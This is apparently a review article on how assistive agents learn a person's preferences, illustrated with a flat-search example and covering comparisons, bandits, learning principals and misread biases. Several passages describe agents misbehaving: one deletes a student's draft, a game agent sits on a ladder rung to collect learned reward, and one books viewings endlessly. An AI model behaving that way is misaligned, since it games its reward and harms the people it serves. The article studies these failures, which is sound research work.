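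The choice of pairs also matters. The number of comparisons needed depends on the gaps between options and on how well the comparisons connect them, a result that *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) credits to Pukdee and colleagues. If the agent only asks the principal to compare flats within the same district, it can't learn how the principal would rank flats in different districts.

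### Getting more from each question

Active learning reduces the number of questions an agent must ask by choosing each one for how much the agent expects to learn from the answer. This is usually measured as the mutual information between the answer and the person's goal.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, applied this to a robot arm that had already watched a person demonstrate a task. The robot identified which aspects of the task it had learned poorly from the demonstrations, such as how far to stay from people, discarded its estimates of them, and focused its questions on them. Over 20 simulated settings, its behaviour scored 13.0% higher after five questions than with standard active learning, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in one setting.

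In some conditions of a 12-person study, the robot also told participants which aspect it was unsure about. These explanations improved learning and reduced the workload participants reported. However, the researchers had given participants the goals and shown them examples of good behaviour, so the study measured how well people convey a known goal. In simulations where only one aspect was poorly taught, explanations helped at first but later made results worse, because answers about one aspect don't show how to balance it against the others. One participant in the study said they were unsure how much to prioritize the aspect the robot asked about.

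When someone almost always picks the same option, response times can help show how strongly they prefer it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a standard model of decisions in which evidence builds up randomly, drifts towards the better option in proportion to its lead, and triggers a choice when it reaches a boundary. With the paper's boundaries, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The average decision takes 0.099 time units for a lead of 5 and about half that, 0.050, for a lead of 10, even though the choices are almost identical. Timing helps less with near-ties, because a lead of 1 takes 0.231 units, only slightly less than the 0.25 for an exact tie.

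*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times help most when preferences are strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proves that for linear reward functions, the error of the standard choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the true weights, while with response times the variance grows only linearly. But the experiments used synthetic and partly synthetic data. In a real flat search, the agent would also have to allow for delays from long listings and interruptions.

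A simpler option is to ask how sure the principal is. Zhang, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Vibrotactile Preference Learning*, had 13 people choose between vibrations of a game controller and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The system treated less confident answers as noisier, so they changed its estimate of what the person wanted much less than confident ones did. Apart from a small allowance for other noise, it assumed that an option with a one-point lead would be chosen in 54% of "very unsure" answers, 72% of middling ones and nearly all "very sure" ones.

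After 40 comparisons, the system predicted 92.3% of the answers in a final test of four pairs per person. Two of the four were the same pair in a different order, and another compared the predicted best vibration with the predicted worst. When participants tuned a favourite vibration by hand, the system ranked it above only 81.2% of possible settings on average. Zhang and colleagues did not test a version without confidence ratings, so their study doesn't show how many questions the ratings saved.

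### When another question is no longer worth it

The 40 comparisons took participants 12 minutes 43 seconds on average, or about 19 seconds each. At that pace, the minimum number of comparisons needed to find one goal among 1,024 would take 11 minutes at an error rate of 20% and almost two hours at 40%. Participants reported a low workload for the 40-question session, but they might not for a session nine times as long.

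An agent can measure this effort in the same points it uses for outcomes. It should keep asking while the expected improvement in its final choice outweighs the effort of the questions needed to achieve it. At the start of the flat search, the agent treats the principal as equally likely to be rent-minded or commute-minded, and it loses one point if it picks the wrong flat. If it chooses immediately, it loses 0.5 points on average. With b at 1, one answer reduces that average loss to 0.27, so the question is worth 0.23 points.

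An agent that judges questions one at a time can stop too early. A second answer cannot improve the choice by itself, because the agent keeps its choice if the two answers agree and is back at 50% if they don't. But if the agent is willing to ask a third question to break a tie, the expected loss falls from 0.27 to 0.18 points, and the agent asks an average of 1.4 questions after the first. Continuing is worthwhile if each question subtracts less than about 0.065 points.

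*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies the same trade-off for an agent that acts repeatedly and loses one point per question. If the agent keeps asking at a fixed rate, its regret grows in proportion to time. The same happens if it asks only during an initial phase, because there is always some chance that it settled on the wrong action. Thompson sampling, a popular method that tries each action as often as it seems likely to be the best, never asks, because asking is never itself the best action. Jeon and Van Roy prefer a method that minimizes the squared expected loss divided by the information gained. Its average regret per round falls towards zero, although the proof covers only a simple model with fixed preferences.

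For a single choice between two flats, the best rule is to stop asking once one answer leads by a certain number. The table shows this rule when each question loses 0.01 points, choosing the wrong flat loses one point, and errors are independent.

| Error rate | Lead at which to stop | Average number of questions | Chance of choosing the wrong flat | Expected loss, including questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
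| 5% | 2 | 2.2 | 0.3% | 0.025 points |
| 20% | 3 | 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.064 points |
| 30% | 4 | 9.3 | 3.3% | 0.126 points |
| 40% | 4 | 13.4 | 16.5% | 0.299 points |

The principal with the 40% error rate answers six times as many questions as the one with the 5% rate, and is still far more likely to get the wrong flat. If the penalty for each question is high, the agent may ask the unsure principal fewer questions. With a penalty of 0.12 points, it would ask the principal with a 20% error rate one question. It would ask the one with a 40% error rate none and pick a flat at random, because one answer would improve the choice by only 0.10 points.

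## What changes when the principal is still finding out what they like?

Asking more questions helps little when a principal has never lived above a bar and is guessing how much they would mind it. They have to try things to find out, and the agent can influence what they try.

### The assistive bandit

The standard model of learning by trying is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines that pay out at different unknown rates and chooses one each round. The player loses out by playing a poor machine, but may never find the best one if they stop testing too early.

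Suppose the principal puts off signing a lease and rents furnished rooms by the week. A good week is worth one point and a bad week is worth nothing. Each room has its own chance of a good week, which the principal can learn only by staying there.

In Chan and colleagues' assistive bandit, the principal starts each round by suggesting an option based on their experience so far. The agent sees the suggestion and chooses either that option or a different one. Only the principal knows how good the result was. So the agent has to infer the principal's tastes from their suggestions, while deciding which experiences the principal gets to learn from.

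### A loss that stops growing and one that doesn't

A principal who already knows the best option, but sometimes suggests another at random, is easy to help. The agent books whichever option the principal has suggested most often. Let f* be the probability that the principal suggests the best option, and f the probability that they suggest a particular worse one. After t rounds, the probability that the worse option has caught up with the best is at most exp(−t(√f* − √f)²). This shrinks so quickly that its sum over all rounds is finite, however long the game lasts. Multiplying by the gap in value, and adding up the worse options, gives

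total regret ≤ sum of gap / (√f* − √f)²

If the agent breaks ties at random, we can compare the bound with the exact long-run total for two options that are one point apart.

| How often the principal suggests the better option | Upper bound on total regret | Exact total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 60% | about 50 | 12 |
| 55% | about 200 | about 50 |

Halving the distance from 50% roughly quadruples the loss, as it did for repeated comparisons. But the loss eventually stops, whereas an agent that carried out every suggestion would lose 0.1 points a round at 90% for as long as the game went on.

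Regret has no such ceiling when the principal is learning. Even for a player who sees every reward, regret grows at least in proportion to log T for some values of the options, where T is the number of rounds. An option that did badly a few times might still be the best, so the player must keep trying it, though less and less often. Chan and colleagues point out that the agent can't know more about the rewards than this player would, so the assistive bandit is at least as hard.

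Log T only doubles between 100 rounds and 10,000. Over a few hundred rounds, a quick learner could therefore lose less than someone who knows the best option but suggests it only 55% of the time.

### How copying can lock in the worse option

An agent can book whatever the principal suggests most often, and this works if the principal knows what they like. Chan and colleagues prove that this strategy can fail permanently if the principal is a greedy learner, someone who always suggests the option with the best record so far.

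Suppose the principal knows that a quiet room gives them a good week half the time. They have never tried the room above the bar, which would give them a good week 60% of the time. They try the bar room first. If the week is bad, which has a 40% chance of happening, the bar room's record is zero out of one, so the principal suggests the quiet room next. Each room has now been suggested once. If the agent breaks ties in favour of the latest suggestion, it books the quiet room, where the principal learns nothing new about the bar room. They then suggest the quiet room every week after that. The pair never discovers that the bar room is better, and loses an average of 0.1 points a week as a result.

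A learner's mistake can lead to more mistakes because it determines what they experience next. An agent that treats the learner's suggestions as noisy reports of a preference they already know assumes that their errors are independent, so it becomes more and more confident in the wrong room.

The agent can fix this by occasionally overruling the principal. For instance, it could book the rooms in turn in weeks 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and follow the principal's most common suggestion in all other weeks. That makes 10 exploratory weeks in the first 100 and 100 in the first 10,000, so the share of exploratory weeks falls towards zero, but the agent never stops trying each room. Chan and colleagues prove that with a schedule of this kind, the average loss per round falls to zero as long as the principal suggests the option with the best record more often than any other. The proof doesn't guarantee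 that the loss falls quickly. With this schedule, the number of exploratory weeks grows as the square root of the time, much faster than log T.

### Why a poor learner can be easy to help

A better learner is not always easier to assist. Chan and colleagues show this with a strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, in which the principal suggests the same room again after a good week and a different room at random after a bad one.

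This is a poor way to choose rooms. With the two rooms above, the principal would leave the bar room after 40% of weeks there and the quiet room after 50%, so in the long run they would spend only about 56% of their time in the better room. But the agent can read every suggestion as a report on the previous week. A suggestion to stay means the week was good, and a suggestion to move means it was bad. The agent can therefore reconstruct the whole history of rewards and use the best available bandit strategy instead of following the suggestions. The pair then does as well as an ideal player who sees the rewards directly.

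The same would be true of a principal who used the suggestions purely as a code, naming one room to mean "last week was good" and another to mean "last week was bad". The suggestions are useful to the agent to the extent that they reveal the principal's experience.

Chan and colleagues express this as a minimum amount of information. If the agent is to choose a wrong option with probability at most f (now the agent's error, not the frequency of a suggestion), the principal's suggestions must carry at least

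(1 − f) log2(N) − 1 bits

about which of the N options is best. For 1,024 rooms, log2(N) is 10. Being wrong at most 5% of the time takes at least 8.5 bits, and being wrong at most 20% of the time takes at least 7. The formula is a slightly looser form of Fano's inequality.

Someone who knows their favourite room could supply all of this information by naming it once. A principal who is still learning what they like has to get it from experience first. If they can only judge each week as good or bad, they gain at most one bit per week, so they would need at least nine weeks before their suggestions could carry 8.5 bits. In practice they would need far more, because they learn about only one of the 1,024 rooms each week.

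### What happened in simulations

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas with simulated principals. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds and had four options, each with a chance of success drawn at random between 0 and 1. Someone who knew the best option from the start and always took it would succeed about 40 times on average. The researchers trained a neural network to assist each type of principal, then measured how many more successes the pair had than the principal alone.

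| Simulated principal | Change in reward when the agent has the right model | Change when the agent assumes the principal knows |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy: takes the option with the best record, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: chooses each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit: favours options that might still turn out well | +2.43 | +1.28 |
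| Gittins index: a near-optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Knows the best option but sometimes errs | +1.46 | +1.46 |

The mostly greedy learner had about six more successes in 50 rounds with the right model than with the wrong one. With the wrong model, every learner except the one using the upper credible limit would have done better with no assistant.

Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most from assistance, as the theory predicts. Its regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner working alone. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse with assistance than alone, even when the agent had the right model. An agent that just copied the learner's suggestions would have done as well as the learner alone, so the loss reflects imperfect training. Small differences elsewhere in the table may have the same cause.

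Agents also did badly when they were trained for the wrong kind of learner. The mostly greedy learner benefited only from the agent trained to help it. But that agent also helped every other learner except the near-optimal one, so it is the safest choice here for a designer who doesn't know how the principal learns.

Part of the damage comes from overconfidence. In a separate test, an agent watched five choices and estimated the four chances of success. When it assumed that the principal already knew the best option, its estimates for three of the five learners were less accurate than the assumption it started with before seeing any choices, that all values were equally likely.

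Across 12 simulated learners, the pair's regret was lower when the first five suggestions carried more information about the best option (correlation −0.82). Most of the 12 were versions of two strategies, differing in how randomly they chose, so they provide less evidence than 12 unrelated learners would. Within each strategy, the learners that chose less randomly were generally easier to help.

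### Explore, observe, exploit

In another version, the agent starts each round by either picking an option itself or letting the principal choose. It learns about the principal's tastes only when the principal chooses.

The trained agents learned to start by picking the options about equally often, which gave the principal a fair idea of each. Next they let the principal choose, and watched. For the remaining rounds, they picked the option the principal seemed to like best. In the search for a room, the agent would book a few weeks in each kind of place, let the principal choose for a while, and then settle on what the principal kept choosing.

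Agents trained to help someone who already knew the best option skipped exploration and began by watching what that person chose. Watching first makes sense when the person already has a preference, but the choices of someone still learning what they like are guesses. The early weeks in bad rooms therefore result from the principal's uncertainty, and the agent can't avoid them by getting better at inference.

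Win-stay-lose-shift was less useful in this version because the principal had to live with their choice whenever the agent let them choose. Suggesting a random room had been only a way to report on last week, but now the principal had to spend a week in that room.

### What a learner reveals to someone watching

Learners do give the agent one advantage, because their choices can show how much worse the other options are. The choices of someone who always picks their favourite don't show this. Someone who is still learning gives up on a terrible room quickly but returns several times to one that is nearly as good as their favourite. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) show that an agent can infer the size of these gaps from the timing of such choices, provided that it knows the learner's method.

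How well this works depends on how much the learner explores. If the learner tries an option n times on average, no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(16√n) in estimating its value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Halving that minimum takes four times as many tries. But good learners soon stop trying bad options, and the sooner they stop, the less evidence the agent gets about those options. The number of times they try a bad option typically grows only with log T, where T is the number of rounds, so going from 100 rounds to 10,000 would lower the minimum error by only about 30%.

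Some learners' choices reveal almost nothing about the gaps between the options' rewards. Guo and colleagues describe a learner who tries options at random for a fixed period and then commits to the one with the best average reward. The early choices don't depend on the rewards, so only the final choice is informative.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, find a similar limit when the agent knows only that the principal's average regret eventually disappears. The agent can learn which option to take. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and it copies the principal's previous choice each time, its total regret is at most one point more than the principal's own. But it can't reliably recover how much the principal values each option. It can if it also assumes that the principal's choices follow a Bradley-Terry-style rule and that their estimates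 approach the true values fast enough.

This result is compatible with the example in which copying locked in the wrong room. The greedy learner in that example doesn't satisfy the assumption, because their average regret may never disappear. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agent also only watches, so it can't deprive the learner of experience. The result guarantees that the agent will do about as well as the learner did, which is little help to someone who learns slowly.

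Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their results to settings where each action changes the situation, which the assistive bandit leaves out. Giles and Chan had already tested such settings in simulation in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020). In their simplest example, a person presses one of two buttons and gets an apple or a banana. The agent sees the fruit but not whether the person enjoys it. If each button is equally likely to give either fruit, someone who knows they like apples has no reason to favour either button, so their choices reveal nothing. Someone still learning their tastes who gets an apple and likes it will tend to press the same button again, because they mistakenly credit the button, and this reveals to the agent that they like apples.

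In a larger test, a simulated person moved around a grid with 25 possible goals, so the agent began by giving the true goal a probability of 4%. A person still learning about the grid conveyed more information than one who already knew it when their choices were fairly random, but less when their choices were more precise. If the agent mistook a learner for someone who already knew the grid, 181 demonstrations raised the probability of the true goal only slightly above 4%. The opposite mistake was about as harmful. An agent that correctly assumed the person was learning often gave the true goal a probability of 20% or more, even when it had the details of the learning rule somewhat wrong.

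The mistakes were worst for the earliest demonstrations. Giles and Chan see this as a reason for the common practice of letting people rehearse before researchers start recording. Rehearsal helps with an unfamiliar task, but it is harder to arrange when someone needs a week in a room to discover their tastes.

An agent that reads a learner's choices perfectly still finds out only what the learner currently believes. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) infer those beliefs, using how often a learner picks each option to estimate how much better the learner thinks one option is than another. If one bad week above the bar left the principal with the mistaken belief that the bar room is worse, the method would correctly recover that belief. An agent that knew the belief was mistaken could suggest trying the room again.

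The method works only while the learner is still choosing different options, because once they almost always choose the same one, their choices don't show how far it leads the others. It also needs good estimates of how often the learner would pick each option at a given moment. A person looking for a room will not provide the kind of data used in one test, where a simulated learner made 20,000 choices and updated its beliefs only after every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 of them.

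### Recommending things to someone who is learning

Recommendation services have a lot of data, but often only on what people accept. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a user who accepts anything that isn't clearly worse than something else they have tried. Only the user sees the resulting reward. The system therefore learns little from an acceptance, which may just reflect curiosity, while a rejection suggests that the user has formed a view.

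That view may be wrong if the user has little experience. The system therefore has to keep the user trying options until their rejections are trustworthy, and only then start dropping the options they reject. For four options and a typical level of curiosity, Yao and colleagues' formula requires 160 acceptances in the first stage for a 5% chance of ending with the wrong option, and 800 for a 1% chance. The number grows in proportion to 1/δ, where δ is the accepted chance of error, and they prove that no method can achieve a better rate. If the system could see the rewards, the number needed would be proportional to log(1/δ), which rises by only about half when δ falls from 5% to 1%.

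A more adventurous user shortens the first stage. Doubling the user's curiosity parameter lowers the two requirements to about 13 and 28 acceptances. The second stage then takes longer, because this user is slower to reject anything.

A follow-up, *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022), lets the system offer two items at a time and see which one the user takes. The guaranteed regret depends on how quickly the user learns. Ignoring constants and slower-growing factors, it grows over T rounds as T^(1/2 + γ), where γ is close to 0 for a user who learns efficiently and approaches 1/2 for one whose estimates never settle. For an efficient learner, regret therefore grows at about the same rate as it would if the system saw the rewards itself. At 10,000 rounds, T^(1/2 + γ) is 100 for γ = 0, 1,000 for γ = 0.25, and 10,000 for γ = 0.5, at which point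 the system is no longer improving.

A user who underrates the best item turns it down, doesn't find out what it's like, and so turns it down again the next time. The system may then take those refusals as evidence that the user dislikes the item, and recommend more of what the user already knows.

### Closer to real people

All the learners described so far are algorithms. Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work, along with using options that never change with circumstances. People may learn differently, and they may stop making honest suggestions if the agent keeps overruling them.

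*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) adds human biases to the simulation by having the principal give losses more weight than gains, overrate small probabilities and underrate large ones. The agent can see what kind of outcome occurred, but not how much the principal values it. It finds the values that best explain the principal's past choices, corrects for the assumed biases and picks the option that then looks best.

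When the riskier of two options was better, the agent's help raised the principal's return only slightly, from 82.0 points to 84.1, while an undistorted learner earned 100.4. The improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). When the safer option was better, the agent's help lowered the return from 161.4 to 159.2, because the principal's caution had been helping. The agent was also given the exact size of the distortion, which it wouldn't know for a real person, and it treated caution as a mistake, when caution might be part of what the principal wants.

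Some experiments have paired agents with people, in games that differ from the assistive bandit. In *Partner-Aware Algorithms in Decentralized Cooperative Bandit Teams* (2021), 24 participants chose the row of a two-by-two grid of slot machines while an agent chose the column. The agent saw only 40% of the coins they won, and it had to choose before it knew the person's row, so it couldn't treat that choice as a suggestion.

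In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) reversed the roles. Their 52 participants played six slot machines for 30 rounds. In each round, they named a machine, saw the agent's recommendation, and made the final choice. The agent could see the winnings.

As in the theory, the algorithm that did better alone wasn't always the better partner. One that rarely explored had a regret of 36 when playing alone, compared with 23 for a standard algorithm, but people did about equally well with either. The best partner was a version of the standard algorithm that explored less as the end approached. Its regret when playing alone was only one point lower than the original's, but people paired with it had six points less regret than those paired with the original.

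Participants switched to the agent's recommendation in only about 4% of rounds, or roughly once per game. The recommendations mostly affected which machines people picked later, so an agent that measured its influence only by immediate switches would have missed most of it.

People also explored differently. Pandya and colleagues sorted 21 participants into a group that tried nearly everything and then settled, and 31 into a group that kept exploring at about the same rate. In the first group, 57% had their best game with the agent that explored less over time. In the second, 39% had their best game with the agent that rarely explored, and only 16% with the agent that was best overall. The researchers formed the groups by hand after seeing the data, and a person's best score in a 30-round game depends heavily on luck.

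## What goes wrong when the agent misreads why the person chose as they did?

An agent draws the wrong conclusion from an accurate record of someone's choices if it assumes they know their own taste when they are still learning it. Other misreadings have the same result. For example, a person may take flat A, 40 minutes from work, because they care about rent, because they underestimated the commute, or because they were tired of looking. All three explanations fit the signed lease, but the right flat to suggest next time depends on which is true.

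### The same behaviour from opposite goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits the source of a person's behaviour into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns R into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. It covers everything about how the person chooses, including biases, false beliefs and slips. An agent that watches the person sees only the policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

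Suppose the principal always picks the cheaper of two flats. They may like low rents and be good at getting what they like, in which case the reward function R subtracts points for rent and the planner p picks the highest score. Or they may like high rents and be perfectly bad at getting them, in which case the reward function is −R and the planner picks the lowest score. The lowest score under −R is the highest under R, so both explanations predict the same choice every time. An agent that believed the second explanation would rent them the most expensive flat it could find.

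A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour is compatible with any goal. So even an agent that could predict everything the principal does could not rule out any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the agent does, its regret under some reward function it hasn't ruled out is at least half the worst possible.

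Scientists often settle such ties by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner p and the reward function R. Reversing both takes only a couple of minus signs, which barely lengthens the program, so the agent can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite.

Some absurd explanations are about as short as any explanation can be. One is that the person has no goal and just behaves this way. Another is that their only goal is to do exactly what they do. Any program for p and R can produce the policy by applying p to R, and a line or two of extra code turns the policy into either of these explanations. The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer, because it would have to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what someone will pay and why the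 effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give qualitative arguments that it is longer, but present this as a conjecture.

The result also depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long. It holds when simple operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

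*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that builds on the paper, points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, no data will ever separate them and a physicist can use either. An agent that serves a principal can't choose freely between R and −R, because it has to act on the goal, and the two lead to opposite flats.

### What a few assumptions can settle

The argument shows that an agent can't learn goals from behaviour without assuming something about how people choose, but working systems do make such assumptions. The Bradley-Terry model already assumes that people pick better options more often than worse ones, which excludes the principal who always gets the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions and enough data will resolve the remaining ambiguity. They note that people constantly judge each other's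 goals and mistakes and often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, since someone who reliably minimises −R also plans in the same way everywhere. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the agent knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

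An agent could learn about a principal's biases from choices where it already knows their goal. For example, if it knows that the principal just wants to pay less for a phone contract, and sees them overlook charges that start after the first year, it could allow for the same blind spot when they compare leases. But Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task, so what the agent learned from phone contracts might not apply to leases.

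Assuming that people's choices are close to optimal rules out absurd explanations for them but leaves many reasonable ones. Interviewed in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (Davey, 2018), the researcher Owain Evans imagines someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Going could be a lapse, or it could reflect how much they value living for the moment. Either way, the person is doing reasonably well by some sensible goal, so the agent can't tell from the assumption whether to protect their next free evening from invitations.

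The agent could ask, but a person who is unsure may not know either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments of their own values change with the order of the questions. They also describe a study in which some participants reversed their view of what was rational after the researchers argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can help show what they want when the decision alone doesn't. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would beat, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. The call makes sense if she wants his money, because the odds favour her. It also makes sense if she has the opposite goal of flattering him by letting him win, because his confidence suggests that he has the winning cards.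 Someone who could see that she was working out the odds and ignoring Bob's manner could tell that she wanted the money.

In a flat search, the agent could similarly record what the principal looks up before choosing. A principal who never checks the travel time to work probably didn't choose flat A for its commute. The agent still has to make an assumption to interpret this evidence, since the principal may already know the route.

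### Writing the mistakes into the model

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) supplies the missing assumptions by describing particular mistakes mathematically. Its model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give far too much weight to immediate rewards. A reward d days away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience.

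With k set to 1, $100 today counts for 100 and $110 tomorrow counts for 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the $100 counts for 3.23 and the $110 for 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. Once those 30 days have passed, they switch to the $100, even though the amounts and payment dates are the same.

How people handle temptation depends on whether they predict it. In the paper's example, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes into the shop. She is "naive", because she didn't predict that the doughnuts would tempt her once she was close. Beth has similar preferences but is "sophisticated". She knows she would give in on the short route, so she takes a longer one that avoids the shop.

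Evans and colleagues used a model that allows for temptation to interpret three walks by one person, who went to a doughnut shop twice and once took a longer route to a café. If a model allows only for random error, the best explanation is that the person prefers doughnuts and took the detour by mistake. The model with temptation gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, because someone who simply liked doughnuts better would have no reason to walk further to avoid them. That probability rose when the researchers assumed from the start that large random errors were less likely.

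In a test with 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% also concluded that the walker preferred the café, which is barely a majority given the margin of error of 7 points. The result shows only that the model's inferences roughly match people's. The walker was invented, so there was no true preference to check against, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

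Their other experiments show that these readings depend on background knowledge. Participants who had seen earlier walks to the café and knew the walker was well informed mostly attributed a stop at the doughnut shop to temptation. Without that background, false beliefs and plain preferences were more common explanations in both the model and people's own accounts. Some thought the walker hadn't known about a closer doughnut shop, or had set off for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

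An agent that assumes people make the wrong kinds of mistakes can explain a person's behaviour perfectly and still do harm. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work, but an agent that accounts only for impatience might conclude that they enjoy writing late at night, and delete the draft so that they can enjoy writing it again.

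Since nobody has a full list of human biases, Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases moved around a grid, then used it to infer those people's rewards. Learning the planner gave better results than assuming the wrong one. But the network only approximated a planner, and its inaccuracies outweighed this benefit. An exact model with slightly wrong assumptions did better, even when the researchers gave the network the true rewards for some tasks. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, agents will need to combine data with what psychologists know about bias.

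### When a known mistake reveals more than a perfect choice

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational principal is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the agent knows how the principal goes wrong.

Suppose a quiet flat is available for only two months, after which the principal would have to move again. A principal who thinks ahead turns it down whether or not they care about quiet, because the second move is too much trouble, so the refusal gives the agent no information about that preference. A short-sighted principal takes the flat if and only if they care about quiet. If the agent initially thought they were equally likely to care or not, their choice gives it one bit of information.

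That advantage depends on the agent knowing the principal is short-sighted. If it assumes they think ahead, it must conclude they accepted because quiet is worth more to them than the trouble of moving twice. It may then pay far too much for quiet in the next flat.

Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. They varied eight kinds of departure from perfect choice, including random error, short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control, and gave the agent the exact kind and degree of each. After watching 30 actions, the agent identified the true reward function better from seven of the eight than from perfect choices, provided the departure had the right strength. It learned the most from optimistic people, and the one exception was a distorted view of gains and losses.

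The comparison favours the biases because the researchers set each one to the strength that most helped learning, and many other strengths made learning harder. Real people also have several biases at once, in unknown amounts. Still, the result fits what happens when people choose between options, where someone who always picks the option they prefer reveals which one it is but little about how strongly they prefer it.

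When the agent assumed that a biased person made only random errors, it could end up with a worse belief about what the person wanted than it started with. An agent that knew the right kind of bias but somewhat misjudged its strength still did better than one that assumed only random error.

### How a small misreading becomes a large loss

People often choose something unpleasant for what it leads to. A principal who gives up a Saturday to view flats does so to find a home, not because they enjoy viewings. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that an agent can fail completely to achieve what the person wants if it treats such a step as even slightly valuable in itself.

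Their example has three states, which fit a principal who occasionally moves house. In an ordinary week, the principal stays in their current home and gains 0 points. In a search week, they view flats and lose 1 point. In the week they move into a flat they love, they gain M points, and then return to ordinary weeks. An agent trying to help can turn an ordinary week into a search week with a small probability ε, because suitable flats rarely come up. Once a search has begun, the agent can sign a lease immediately or keep booking viewings.

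With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle takes 102 weeks on average: 100 ordinary weeks, one search week and one moving week. It brings in 99 points, or 0.97 a week, and no policy does better. The worst policy starts a search and never ends it, so it scores −1 a week forever.

The error enters through the value of each state, meaning how much better the future looks from there than from an ordinary week. The value of a search week is (M − 1)/(1 + 2ε), or about 97 points, because a wonderful flat is one step away. Suppose the agent's learned reward is 97% true reward and 3% value. Its score for a search week is then

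0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97 ≈ 1.94

Endless viewings therefore seem to the agent to earn 1.94 points a week, while signing the lease and starting a new cycle seems to earn only about 1.00. So the agent keeps booking viewings, and the principal loses a point every week.

A share of roughly ε + 1/M of the value is enough to cause this. The table gives the exact figures, which follow from the conditions in the paper's proof.

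| Points for moving in (M) | Weekly chance that a search can start (ε) | Best possible average per week | Share of value at which the agent never signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.75 | 22% |
| 100 | 10% | 8.25 | 12% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.97 | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 9.79 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.2% |

As the prize gets larger and rarer, the tolerable error shrinks towards zero. The paper's main theorem is that, for any fixed share of value, however small, the agent ends up at −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. This happens because the agent can't return often to the best state but can stay indefinitely in a promising but unpleasant one.

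Ordinary comparisons can produce this error without any mistake by the principal. Suppose the agent asks whether they would rather spend Saturday viewing a flat or at home, and they choose the viewing because of where it might lead. A standard reward model is trained as if people compared only the rewards within the two options, but people may also count the value of the state in which each option ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if they do, and every question compares two single steps from the same starting point, the learned reward equals the value function, apart from a constant. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more doesn't help. With ε = 0.01, an agent with this learned reward never signs as long as M is above 1.01, which covers almost every case in which moving is worthwhile. If the options are longer than one step, the agent learns a mixture of reward and value.

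Marklund and colleagues describe a similar failure in an earlier experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must use a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because the function rewarded it for being about to succeed. They also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Resisting the urge for one minute is a step towards recovery, but an agent that values the step itself could repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely, particularly since it would earn no more reward once a cured patient left.

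The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. A principal would also notice after a few months of viewings that something was wrong and could tell the agent to stop, though the same error might then appear in another intermediate step.

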